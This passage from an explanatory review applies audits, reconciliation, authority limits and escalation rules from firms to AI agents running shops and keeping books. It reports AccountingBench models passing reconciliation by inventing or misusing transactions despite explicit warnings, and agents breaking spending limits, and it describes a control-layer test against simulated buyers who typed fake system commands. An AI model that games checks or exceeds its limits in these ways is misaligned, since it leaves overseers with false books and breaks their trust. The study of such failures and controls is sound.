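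### Temporary workers and permanent records

*Fluid Structure, Rigid Record* (Zhu, 2026) starts from the organization instead of the single agent. It proposes that software assemble a team of temporary agents for each task and dissolve it afterwards, keeping only the record and the rules for changing it.

Zhu divides the record into four stores. Runtime is a disposable workspace for the current task. The Log lists every accepted event, and only ordinary software can add to it. Artifacts holds approved work, such as reports and data, and Knowledge holds reviewed lessons and procedures. A working agent can write only in Runtime and has to propose any change to Artifacts or Knowledge to a reviewer.

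If the shop's agent proposed "milk ordered, 40 crates" for the permanent record, a reviewer could compare the note with the supplier's reply and reject it. Reviewing every note would take a lot of time and work, so Zhu lets routine, reversible changes go through under rules approved in advance, with spot checks later. The milk note might well count as routine and be recorded before anyone checks it.

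Each document has one pointer to its current version, and an agent sees older versions only if it asks for them. A Registrar, which Zhu compares to a librarian, maintains the pointers and indexes. It can report that two records disagree but cannot decide which one is right. If the workspace is lost, software can rebuild the task's state by replaying the Log, as long as the files the Log refers to still exist.

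The idea resembles good office practice, but there is little evidence for it. Zhu has built a prototype and run small tests, and makes no broad claim about performance. The design also gives reviewers great influence over what future agents treat as true. If a reviewer misses a false lesson, it enters Knowledge as an approved fact, and later agents have more reason to rely on it than on an ordinary note.

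### Five ways a memory can fail

A discount agreed in January reaches the customer in March only if somebody wrote it down, the record was correct, it is still valid, no other record contradicts it, and whoever serves her looks it up. If each of these five conditions independently holds 95% of the time, the customer gets the right price only $0.95^5$, or 77%, of the time. A perfect search tool would raise this to 81%, because it fixes only the last step. Agents in charge of real businesses have made comparable mistakes. Luna, which ran a shop, forgot an attendance policy, and an agent at a café repeated orders.

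When nobody writes a fact down, organizations most often rely on a colleague to remember it. If three people heard a manager make a promise, and each has an even chance of remembering it later, there is an 88% chance that at least one will, provided their memories are independent. Ten agent sessions that read the same memory file lack this protection, because a fact missing from the file is missing from all of them. Firms also make a named person responsible for each record, which gives someone a reason to notice missing information. Developers can instead use software that records information automatically, as dos Santos Filho does, but it saves only what passes through the channel it monitors.

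A wrong entry is harder to spot than a missing one. Offices ask people to initial an entry and note its source so that a colleague can go back to the letter or the person who took the call. The links from decisions to conversations in ESAA-Conversational serve the same purpose. Without such links, an agent may treat its own earlier guess as an established fact and base new notes on it. Luo and colleagues cite research in which errors spread through agents' memories this way, and agents whose memory stores kept growing performed worse. An append-only log does not help by itself, since it keeps false entries along with true ones.

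Other entries were once correct but are now out of date. Luo and colleagues warn that outdated knowledge often fails without any sign, because an old note about milk prices matches a question about milk prices as well as a new one does. Favoring recent notes is a crude remedy, because it might rank a week of delivery notes above the January promise, which still holds. Offices put a version date on each document, and often a review date by which its owner must confirm or withdraw it. A scaffold could easily flag notes past their review date, but someone would still have to check whether they were true.

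When people keep copies of a record, the copies often contradict each other. For example, the manager's notebook may list a customer's discount as 10% while the till has 15%. A clerk can ask the manager, who promised the discount and has the authority to settle the matter. An agent's search may return both figures, or only the one worded more like the question, and then the agent won't know there is a conflict. Zhu's pointer to a single current version prevents some of this, but it has to point to the right version, and the newest entry may be a typing error.

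The discount may also be recorded correctly but never looked up, because a new cashier has no reason to suspect it exists. In a shop with long-serving staff, someone at the next till calls out that this customer pays less. Wu and colleagues' memory agent does a similar job, but it requires an extra model working at every step. For facts about a particular customer or supplier, it takes less work to attach them to that account, so that the till applies the discount automatically or the scaffold loads the note whenever the name comes up. This doesn't work when nobody foresaw that a fact would be relevant, for example if a customer mentions her son's nut allergy in January and then orders a cake in June.

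## How do audits and reconciliation catch false records?

Better memory is of little use to a firm whose records are wrong. A false entry looks much like a true one, so firms find false entries by comparing records with each other and with evidence outside the books. These comparisons are part of internal control, the rules and checks that prevent or detect errors and misconduct.

### Two entries for every payment

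In double-entry bookkeeping, a shop records every transaction in at least two accounts, as a debit in one and a credit in another, and total debits must equal total credits. When the manager pays $300 for milk, she credits $300 to the cash account and debits $300 to the stock account. If she types 30 in one of them by mistake, the totals differ and she knows there is an error.

The totals still match if a bookkeeper forgets a payment, enters it twice, records it in the wrong account or invents one. Language models mostly make errors of this kind. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) tested whether models could turn evidence of real cryptocurrency transactions into entries for a particular firm's books. In the best of three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time, and the entries nearly always balanced. Yet the best model's average score was 77%, because models chose the wrong account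 or left out required lines.

### Reconciling the bank account

Reconciliation means comparing two independent records, or a record and a physical count, and explaining every difference. Suppose that at the end of the month the shop's books show $2,400 in the bank, while the bank's statement shows $2,310. The manager looks for items that appear in only one of the two and finds three. A supplier has not yet cashed her check for $150. She paid in $200 on the last evening, too late for the statement. And the bank charged a $40 fee that she had not entered in the books. She adjusts each side for what it lacks:

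$$\text{Bank: } 2{,}310 + 200 - 150 = 2{,}360$$

$$\text{Books: } 2{,}400 - 40 = 2{,}360$$

The shop has $2,360, a figure that appeared in neither record. She enters the fee in the books. The check and the deposit need no new entry, but both should appear on a later statement. If the $200 deposit is still missing after a week, someone may have kept the money.

The comparison is informative because the bank and the manager made their records separately. AI Lab Library's *Step 5, Bank reconciliation* points out that books built from bank statements match them perfectly. Reconciling such books would reveal no discrepancy, even if half the shop's cash sales had never reached the bank.

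A careless or dishonest manager can also force the two sides to match. Suppose she overlooks the fee, so the bank side comes to $2,360 while the books still show $2,400. To close the gap, she makes up a second deposit in transit, for $40, and adds it to the bank side. A reviewer who checks only the totals will approve the reconciliation, but checking the next statement for the $40 would show that it never arrived.

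### Counting what is on the shelf

A shop has to count its stock to check its records, because no outside party keeps a second record as a bank does for cash. Stock records are often wrong, even in ordinary firms. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. Kang and Gershwin add, apparently from the same data, that 20% of the records were off by six or more items, so most of the errors were smaller than that. This retailer may not be unusual, since ECR Group cites earlier research that put the share of wrong records between 65% and 80%.

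A small error in a stock record can last a long time if a computer does the reordering. If the record shows twelve cartons of cream but the shelf is empty, the computer orders none. Nobody can buy cream, so no sale changes the record, and the error remains until someone checks the shelf.

Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in record inaccuracy, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. The retailer therefore could not have fixed its records by replacing its few worst managers. DeHoratius and Raman also found that stock auditing practices were associated with more accurate records.

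The retailer stayed in business with these records, so a firm can evidently tolerate many small errors. These errors are a bigger problem for an agent that cannot see the shelves. An agent running one of these stores from the stock records alone would start out wrong about most products.

### Dividing a transaction among several people

Under separation of duties, no one person controls a transaction from beginning to end. One employee approves a payment, another makes it, and a third reconciles the bank account. A manager who does all three can invent a supplier, pay the money to herself and sign off the statement. Separation also exposes honest mistakes, because the clerk who counted thirty crates will object to an invoice for forty. It adds to the wage bill, though, and a shop with two employees can separate only some of these duties.

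Senior people can often get around these checks. *Financial Statement Fraud*, published by Inscribe, which sells fraud-detection software, notes that the people who falsify a firm's accounts are typically the ones who produce and review them. It cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000 and ran for 23 months.

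In an independent audit, someone not involved in the work selects records and checks them against evidence that the record keepers do not control. An auditor might ask the bank for the balance, or visit a supplier to see whether it exists. *The Fabricator*, an Australian government page on fraud, mentions a cleaner convicted of claiming $1 million from the national disability scheme for services never provided. Invoices for such services can add up correctly, so an auditor would have to ask the clients whether the cleaner came.

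| Check | What it compares | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Debits and credits | A different amount in each account | An invented sale entered in both |
| Bank reconciliation | The books and the bank's record | An unrecorded fee, a missing deposit | A real payment to a fake supplier |
| Physical count | Stock records and shelves | Theft, spoilage, short deliveries | An inflated price |
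| Separation of duties | Several people's knowledge of one transaction | One person's error or fraud | A fraud they commit together |
| Independent audit | Selected records and outside evidence | What insiders overlook or hide | Faults in records nobody selected |

### Digging up roads in Indonesia

It is hard to measure whether audits reduce theft because thieves hide what they take. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) addressed this with a randomized experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money, typically about $8,800 per village. Villages normally had a 4% chance of a government audit, but Olken randomly chose some to be audited with certainty. A member of his study team told each of these villages at its planning meeting, before construction began, and the government audit agency later confirmed the audit by letter.

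Once the roads were finished, engineers independent of the government audits dug core samples to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel each road contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared what each road should have cost with what the village reported. Some material always blows away or sinks in, so his team built four short test roads, measured everything that went into them, and used the results to allow for normal losses.

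In villages with the usual audit risk, 27.7% of the reported spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. For the roads alone, one method gives a smaller drop of 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But when Olken included the culverts and walls built along with the roads, every method gave a drop of about nine points. The working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that the savings more than justified the cost of the audits.

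Most of the reduction in missing money seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those they visited only afterward, when the engineers had already measured the roads. Nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities rather than inflated prices. Anyone can ask what a truckload of gravel costs, but a village official could reasonably expect that nobody would dig up the road to check how much was there.

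Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was guaranteed. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt or a tender that broke the rules, and procedural problems do not prove theft. Officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors did not examine. Punishment mattered too, as Olken estimates that a guaranteed audit cut missing spending to about 6% where the village head faced reelection within two years.

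### When the auditor works for the firm

Olken's auditors worked for the government, but many auditors work for the firm they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each industrial plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. The price was often below the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably took none. As a result, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did.

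Gujarat's regulator could already strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a more thorough reform at 473 plants. Half of them, chosen at random, had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the repeat readings.

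Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The difference held among auditors who worked under both systems at once, so the reform had not simply brought in more honest people. The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed, although they found some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

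### An agent closes the books

*AccountingBench* (2025) tests whether language models can keep a company's books month after month. Penrose, which created the test, sells accounting software and so has a commercial interest in the result. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (Public Accountant, 2025) reports that the test used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and compared the models' balances with a human accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. By the end, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

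The models had to reconcile their accounts each month, and they kept passing the checks while the books got worse. According to Penrose, quoted in a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, they sometimes passed by inventing transactions or using unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. One agent struggling with a discrepancy decided to "find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

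Searching through combinations of transactions can often turn up a false explanation that matches a discrepancy to the cent. Twenty transactions can be combined in $2^{20}$ ways, or slightly more than a million. If they add up to $10,000, there are also about a million possible totals in whole cents, so each total has about one combination on average. A person would give up long before finding a match, but an agent can write a program that tries every combination.

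Penrose had explicitly forbidden such tricks. A member of its team wrote in the discussion that the warnings made the tricks less frequent at first, but that models eventually ignored the warnings. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the audit experiments to agents. Olken's officials and Gujarat's auditors had money and positions to lose, whereas an agent has no salary and, in a fresh session, does not remember the last audit unless the result is in its notes. Audits of agents may therefore have to rely mainly on finding errors and less on deterrence.

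The team attributed the good results in the first month to correct opening balances and eight months of past entries that the models could imitate. Each later month began from balances that the model itself had produced. In one case, the opening balance of a bank account differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. Faced with such discrepancies, models tended to do nothing or make one superficial attempt to correct them, and then carried the error forward. A full context window was not the only problem, because the scaffold reset the models' context each month and they could look up earlier decisions.

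*AccountingBench* covers a single company and models from mid-2025. Its main chart shows the most accurate of three runs, which overstates the models' typical accuracy. Newer models have done better, but not reliably. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave agents 160 accounting tasks set in ten simulated companies. According to Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, Claude Fable 5 led in July, meeting 56.4% of experts' criteria on a typical attempt. No model fully solved more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight of its runs. The best models could often find the right figures but mishandled the next steps. *APEX-Accounting* recommends training models to point out contradictions in the documents and to refuse entries that the evidence does not support.

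### Checking an agent against itself

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent learns that its figures disagree. The study gave six models 710 bundles of invented but realistic business documents, such as invoices, bank statements and contracts. For each bundle, the model had to write the accounting entries, cite the documents behind them, and produce a balance sheet, a summary of what the firm owns and owes. Ordinary software then calculated the balance sheet implied by the model's entries.

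The two balance sheets often differed. The one implied by DeepSeek Chat's entries was correct in 47% of the ordinary cases, but the one it reported was correct in only 7%. GPT-5 was much more consistent. Its implied and reported balance sheets were each correct in about 46% of cases, the best result for reported balance sheets.

Tumpati and colleagues then tested three of the inconsistent models on a smaller set of 143 bundles. They showed each model where its reported balance sheet differed from the one its entries implied, and let it revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, a large gain for a check that takes little effort.

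However, 23 of these bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice with the wrong total. The right response was to identify the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet. After the feedback, the three models identified three, four and twelve fewer contradictions (drops of 13, 17 and 52 percentage points), though the smallest drop could be chance. The feedback pointed to the gap between the models' own figures, and they tried to close it instead of checking whether the documents were wrong.

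This check compared two things the model had written. It catches addition errors well, but it misses a false entry that was carried correctly into the balance sheet. The shop's agent has the same problem if it wrote both its memory file and its stock sheet, and both wrongly show forty crates of milk. To find the error, the scaffold would have to bring in the supplier's reply, the delivery note or a clerk's count. Without that evidence, an agent may keep treating an order as delivered when it has not arrived, and an evaluator agent that reads only the first agent's report is no better able to correct the mistake.

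Asking agents to cite their sources helps only if someone opens the cited documents. In *FinBalance*, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it chose the right account and amount. Stronger instructions about citation lowered this rate by 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26, so the model mostly had trouble telling similar documents apart. Real paperwork would probably be harder, because the benchmark uses clean text with no missing pages or handwriting.

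### How often is it worth checking?

A firm that checks too seldom pays for errors that go unnoticed, and one that checks constantly pays for the checking. Suppose a check costs $K$ and finds every error, new errors appear at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, and each costs $h$ for every day it lasts. If the firm checks every $T$ days, an error lasts $T/2$ days on average, so the total cost per day is

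$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2}$$

The first term falls as checks become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\lambda h}}$$

If counting the fridge costs $50 in wages, an error appears on 2% of days, and each error costs $20 a day, the shop should count about every 16 days. If an error costs four times as much, it should count twice as often.

The formula assumes that an error does the same harm each day. In *AccountingBench* the harm grew because later entries built on earlier mistakes. A firm in that position should check more often than the formula suggests. It would also have to correct every month since the first mistake, so it has good reason to reconcile each month's books before opening the next.

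For agents, the cost of a check depends heavily on whether the evidence is digital or physical. Software can compare the ledger with the bank's record every night for almost nothing. Counting crates still takes a person, and ECR Group notes that most stores already spend almost 10% of their sales on labor. A shop could have someone count a few random products each day, focusing on those whose records are most often wrong. As with the repeat readings in Gujarat, whoever does the work should not know in advance which products will be counted.

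AI bookkeeping can save time even when people review the work. Public Accountant describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants who used AI bookkeeping tools finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, with no loss of quality. They spent less of their time on data entry and more on clients and checking the work.

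## What do job roles, authority limits and escalation rules do?

Firms try to prevent bad decisions by limiting what each employee may decide alone, whereas an audit may find an improper refund weeks after the shop has paid it. A typical role combines a set of duties, a spending limit, a list of actions that need someone else's approval, and a requirement to escalate unusual cases, which means passing the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority.

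In a grocery chain, a cashier might have authority to refund up to $50 and a shop manager up to $500, while larger claims go to an area manager. The cashier has to know the common cases and whom to call about the rest, but she doesn't need to know the law on food poisoning or the terms of the supplier contracts. The limit also caps the shop's loss at $50 if a forged receipt fools her. A fraudster can get around this with ten receipts for $49, so a limit on each refund works best alongside a limit on the day's total.

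### One manager for fifty workers

The economist Luis Garicano built a model in 2000 that explains why firms divide knowledge this way. In the model, workers face both common and rare problems. Learning to solve a rare problem takes as much effort as learning to solve a common one, but the knowledge is used less often, so teaching it to everyone is wasteful. Workers therefore learn to solve the common problems and refer the rest to a manager. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys the research that followed.

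Suppose each of $n$ workers meets one problem per period and can solve a share $F$ of them. Each referral takes a share $h$ of the manager's time, whether or not she knows the answer. She has only one unit of time, so

$$n\,h\,(1-F) \le 1$$

If workers solve 80% of their problems and each referral takes 0.1 units of the manager's time, each worker uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 units. One manager can therefore serve 50 workers. If training raises the share of problems workers solve to 90%, she can serve 100.

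Without her, the fifty workers would solve 40 of their 50 problems. If she can solve three quarters of the ten they refer, the total rises to 47.5. The remaining 5% can go to an area manager, who has time for 200 workers and their four managers if each referral takes as long as it does for her. Garicano proved that, under his assumptions, the most efficient organization has this pyramid shape, with fewer people at each higher level and rarer problems reaching the top.

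In the model, workers always know when they can't solve a problem. Suppose instead that they recognize only half of the problems they can't solve. Of the ten hard problems, they refer five and get the other five wrong. The manager is then busy only half the time, so head office might conclude that her staff are unusually good and give her fifty more workers. That would double the unnoticed mistakes. Hiring a more knowledgeable manager would not help, because the problems that workers fail to recognize never reach her.

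Firms tie escalation to something visible, such as the size of a refund or any mention of illness, instead of leaving it to the worker's judgment. Such a rule catches some cases the worker would have mishandled, but it also escalates many she could have handled. If it escalates 30% of all cases, one manager can serve only 33 workers.

An agent that does not notice its own errors has the same problem. Who the agent escalates to also matters. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out that if one worker doesn't know how to program a robot, ten similar workers won't either. An agent that refers a hard case to another copy of the same model, with the same notes, may gain very little.

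### The person who signs and the person who decides

Requiring a superior to approve a decision does not ensure that the superior really makes it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually accept it, because an alternative she picked blindly could be worse.

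In their model, the boss learns enough to judge a proposal independently with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. The subordinate has real authority when only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability $(1-E)\,e$. Suppose a shop manager is well informed about 90% of the purchases she proposes, and the area manager who must approve them is well informed about 20%. The shop manager effectively decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of them. If the area manager takes on more shops and can look into only 10%, the shop manager's share rises to 81%, although the approval rule has not changed.

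Closer supervision also discourages initiative. Finding a better supplier takes effort, and a manager has less reason to make that effort if she expects her boss to overrule her. Aghion and Tirole therefore treat delegation as a trade-off in which the firm gains initiative and loses control.

A field experiment in Pakistan suggests that some organizations lose too much initiative by restricting their employees' authority. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2020), Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat worked with the government of Punjab and 600 officers who bought supplies for public offices. Normally a separate monitor had to approve the purchases. When the researchers shifted some of that authority to the officers, the prices they paid fell by 9% on average, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal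 year.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, concludes that elaborate checks before a purchase probably do more harm than good in many places. It recommends more autonomy, with rigorous audits afterward. This is compatible with Olken's finding that audits reduced the money missing from Indonesian road projects, because his auditors could not delay a purchase by withholding a signature. An approval step also gives power to the approver, who may be slow, overloaded or corrupt.

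### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

Developers can give an agent a role by writing in its instructions that it is the shop's sales manager and must never sell a certain jacket for less than $90, or by having the scaffold block any sale of that jacket the agent proposes below $90. The first method works only if the model remembers the rule and follows it. In Chen's experiments, agents often broke a spending limit after compaction had removed it from their context, whereas a limit in the payment software would have stayed in force.

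Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, built software of the second kind, which sits between an agent's decision and its execution. It has four sets of rules:

- Role rules determine which agent may propose, revise or authorize an action.
- Gate rules compare the proposal with limits such as a minimum price, and then approve it, revise it, block it or escalate it.
- Escalation rules cover proposals beyond the agent's authority, conflicting limits and stalled negotiations, which can go to a person or to a trusted program.
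- Audit rules record each proposal, the checks on it and the outcome.

Shi and colleagues tested the control layer in price negotiations against 50 simulated buyers designed to cause trouble. Some invented a personal crisis to force the price down, some tried to get the seller's bank details, and others typed fake system commands. The seller opened at $180 and could not go below $90, and the buyer could not pay more than $120. When GPT-5.4 played the seller without controls, 94% of the negotiations ended in a deal, but only 12% ended in a deal with no violations. With the control layer, 96% ended in a deal with no violations.

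A separate run compared several kinds of control.

| Control on the seller | Negotiations with a violation | Deals without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Policy stated in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Software check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Software that blocks violations | 0% | 62% |
| Control layer without automatic revision | 0% | 60% |
| Full control layer | 0% | 94% |

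Stating the policy in the prompt did not help. The difference between 94% and 98% is two negotiations out of 50, which could be chance. Gloaguen and colleagues' programming agents did follow their instruction files, but nobody was trying to talk them out of it. Blocking stopped the violations, but many negotiations stalled. The average was more than eight rounds with blocking, compared with about three under the full control layer.

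The full layer did better because it replaced a forbidden offer with the nearest permitted one, such as $90 instead of $85. Shi and colleagues count this as escalation, although no one with more knowledge or authority looked at the case. In the main test, the layer made 48 such replacements in 50 negotiations. If each case had gone to a person, that person would have received almost one referral per customer and might soon have approved them without reading them. Ordinary customers would cause fewer referrals, but the experiment does not show how well human escalation would work.

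The share of clean deals is more informative than the absence of violations, because the software checked for much the same things that the study counted as violations. With GPT-5.4, the controls also reduced the seller's average reward by about a third. The reward is profit above the minimum price, less a small penalty for each round. This comparison favors the uncontrolled seller, because a sale below the minimum counts as zero profit instead of a loss. Shi and colleagues warn that a buyer who worked out the rule could hold out for exactly $90, but they did not test this.

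Software can enforce only the limits that someone has written down and that it has the data to check. If a shop's agent orders forty crates of milk when the shop needs thirty, the order is still within the agent's role and budget, so a control layer would let it through.

### Companies made of agents

Besides setting limits, some developers have copied the organization chart. Anthropic, for instance, added a merchandise agent and a CEO agent to Project Vend. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system with a human chief executive and a founding staff of agents, including a human resources manager and a chief operating officer. When a project needs a skill that the staff lack, the human resources agent searches a library of ready-made agents and gives the chief executive a shortlist.

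The chief operating officer divides the project into tasks and assigns each to an agent. A task that depends on another cannot start until a supervisor has accepted the earlier result. If a supervisor has not accepted a task's result after three rounds of review, the task goes to a higher supervisor. A task fails if it runs for more than an hour, and the project pauses if it exceeds its budget. These limits prevent agents from sending the same bad work back and forth forever.

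OneManCompany succeeded on 84.67% of the tasks in PRDBench, a set of 50 software projects that each start from a written list of requirements. The best earlier result was 69.19%. This does not show that the company structure caused the improvement, because OneManCompany used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for much of the work, while the earlier results came from other models, and Yu and colleagues did not test the system without its reviews, hiring or hierarchy. They report a cost of about $6.91 per project but had no cost figures for the other systems.

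Cursor, which sells AI programming tools, arrived at a hierarchy of agents by trial and error, according to its blog post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). It first had many agents of equal rank choose their own work and coordinate through a shared file. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because most were waiting for others to release the file. The agents also tended to avoid difficult tasks. Cursor then divided them into planners, which study the code and write tasks, and workers, which each finish a task without consulting other workers. It also tried adding an integrator to control quality, but dropped the role because it delayed the work more than it helped. This is one company's experience and not a controlled comparison.

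### Do agents need fixed roles?

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, argues that developers should stop assigning roles to capable agents. People need time and training to change jobs, but a language model can be an architect in one task and an analyst in the next without either. Garicano's theory gives this argument some support, because his hierarchy reduces how much people have to learn, and copies of one model have all learned the same things.

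Dochkina compared several ways of organizing a group of agents. In the coordinator arrangement, one agent plans the work and assigns roles, and the others carry out their parts at the same time. In the sequential arrangement, agents work one at a time in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of the agents before it, chooses its own role and may decide not to contribute. With 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential groups scored 0.875 for quality and the coordinated groups 0.767. With two other models, the sequential groups also scored higher, by about 12%.

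However, the sequential agents could also build on finished work, while the coordinator's agents could not see what the others were doing. A smaller pilot with a weaker model suggests that seeing others' work mattered more than who picked the roles. In that pilot, the sequential groups scored 0.724 and the coordinator's groups 0.640, but agents that chose their own roles and saw only a record of roles from earlier tasks scored 0.503.

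Dochkina also compared self-chosen and fixed roles more directly, in groups of eight. Self-chosen roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered that of GLM-5, an open model, from 0.574 to 0.519. The stronger model gained slightly and the weaker one lost more, so the results give little support for dropping roles in general.

The tasks and the scoring further limit the conclusion. Dochkina generated the tasks artificially. A typical one was to plan a company's move to a new security system. Another language model graded the answers for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness. No one carried out the plans, and no human graders checked the scores. Dochkina acknowledges that a model used as a judge may give longer answers higher scores. This could favor a group in which each agent adds to the earlier agents' work.

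The agents also had no money to spend and no customers to make promises to. Roles in a firm divide up expertise, but they also limit what one person can do alone, as in separation of duties, and make someone answerable for a matter from one month to the next. Dochkina's eight-agent groups invented 5,006 different role names during the experiment. Inventing new roles may suit a series of unrelated reports, but when a customer is promised a discount in January, someone still needs to be responsible for it in March.

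One of Dochkina's results is relevant to escalation. Claude agents chose to sit out 8.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GLM-5. Dochkina takes this as a sign that Claude is better at judging its own competence. The evidence would be stronger if the study had shown that the agents that sat out would have done poor work.

### When a team of agents beats one

A more basic question is whether a task needs several agents at all. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In independent teams, agents worked separately and software combined their answers without comparing them. In centralized teams, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In decentralized teams, agents debated each other. Hybrid teams had a leader but also allowed some direct discussion between agents. Every arrangement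 used the same tools and instructions, and each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent.

The table shows a single agent's average success rate and how far above or below it the best and worst kinds of team scored.

| Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% |
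| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average effect was −0.3%, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, one agent could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the leader could combine their findings. In Minecraft, making an object takes a few steps that depend on each other. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its steps on messages.

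Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because there is less left to improve and coordination takes just as much effort. This threshold is a rough guide at best. Single agents scored well above 45% on office tasks, yet decentralized teams still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, single agents scored well below 45%, but no kind of team improved on them much. The statistical model behind the estimate explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance on results not used to fit it, though it picked the best arrangement for 87% of them.

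Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the agents' logs. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The comparison favors checking work before combining it, but error amplification did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other differences between the teams.

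The strict budget also makes teams look worse than they might in practice, since a shop that hires a second worker does not normally halve the first one's hours. But more agents do not guarantee better work even when the budget grows. In Dochkina's experiments, groups of 256 agents did no better than groups of 64, and almost half of the agents in the largest groups were idle. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that few studies have examined the number of agents, coordination overhead and performance together in software projects.

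A grocery chain could reasonably have three agents each research a different milk supplier at the same time and a fourth compare the offers. It would gain little by dividing the work on a single milk order among them, because the right quantity depends on the stock count, the school's reservation and the supplier's reply, and one agent can read all three.

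## What do managers, feedback and reviews add?

A spending limit stops the worst decisions but doesn't catch smaller problems, such as a shop's stock sheet being late three weeks in a row. In a grocery chain, the area manager is supposed to notice these. He also sets goals, like wasting at most one crate of milk a week, and teaches the shop manager how to forecast demand for a holiday weekend. If she keeps failing, he can move her to a smaller shop or replace her.

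These four functions affect different parts of the model of drift and repair. Noticing decline raises $c$, the chance that someone catches and fixes a fault, and teaching lowers $e$, the chance of a new one. Replacing a worker exchanges one person's $e$ for another's. Setting a goal defines what counts as drift. An area manager who notices mistakes but doesn't teach workers how to avoid them will keep correcting the same ones.

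### What a good boss is worth

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) studied a service company whose computers timed every customer transaction, using daily records for 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses between 2006 and 2010. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the economists could compare the same person's output under different bosses. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile of quality with one at the 90th raised a team's output by about as much as adding a tenth worker to a team of nine.

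The estimates imply that a boss one standard deviation better than average raised each worker's output modestly, by about half a transaction per hour on an average of 10.3. A worker one standard deviation better than average handled 1.3 more per hour. Bosses matter because their effect applies to each of the nine workers they supervise. The study also estimated that the average boss is 1.75 times as productive as the average worker, but this assumes that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th.

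Much of a good boss's influence fades. About 35% of the difference a particular boss made remained after six months, and 26% after a year. Lazear and colleagues could not tell whether the lost part was motivation or forgotten teaching. These figures also exclude any skill that all bosses taught equally well. The company seems to have replaced some of its poor bosses, since those in the bottom tenth were more than twice as likely to leave as the rest.

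These bosses mostly taught and motivated people who repeated one task, and rarely assigned work or hired. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) tested a broader kind of management by giving free consulting to randomly chosen weaving plants in India. The consultants introduced practices such as recording defects daily and tracking the yarn in stock, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

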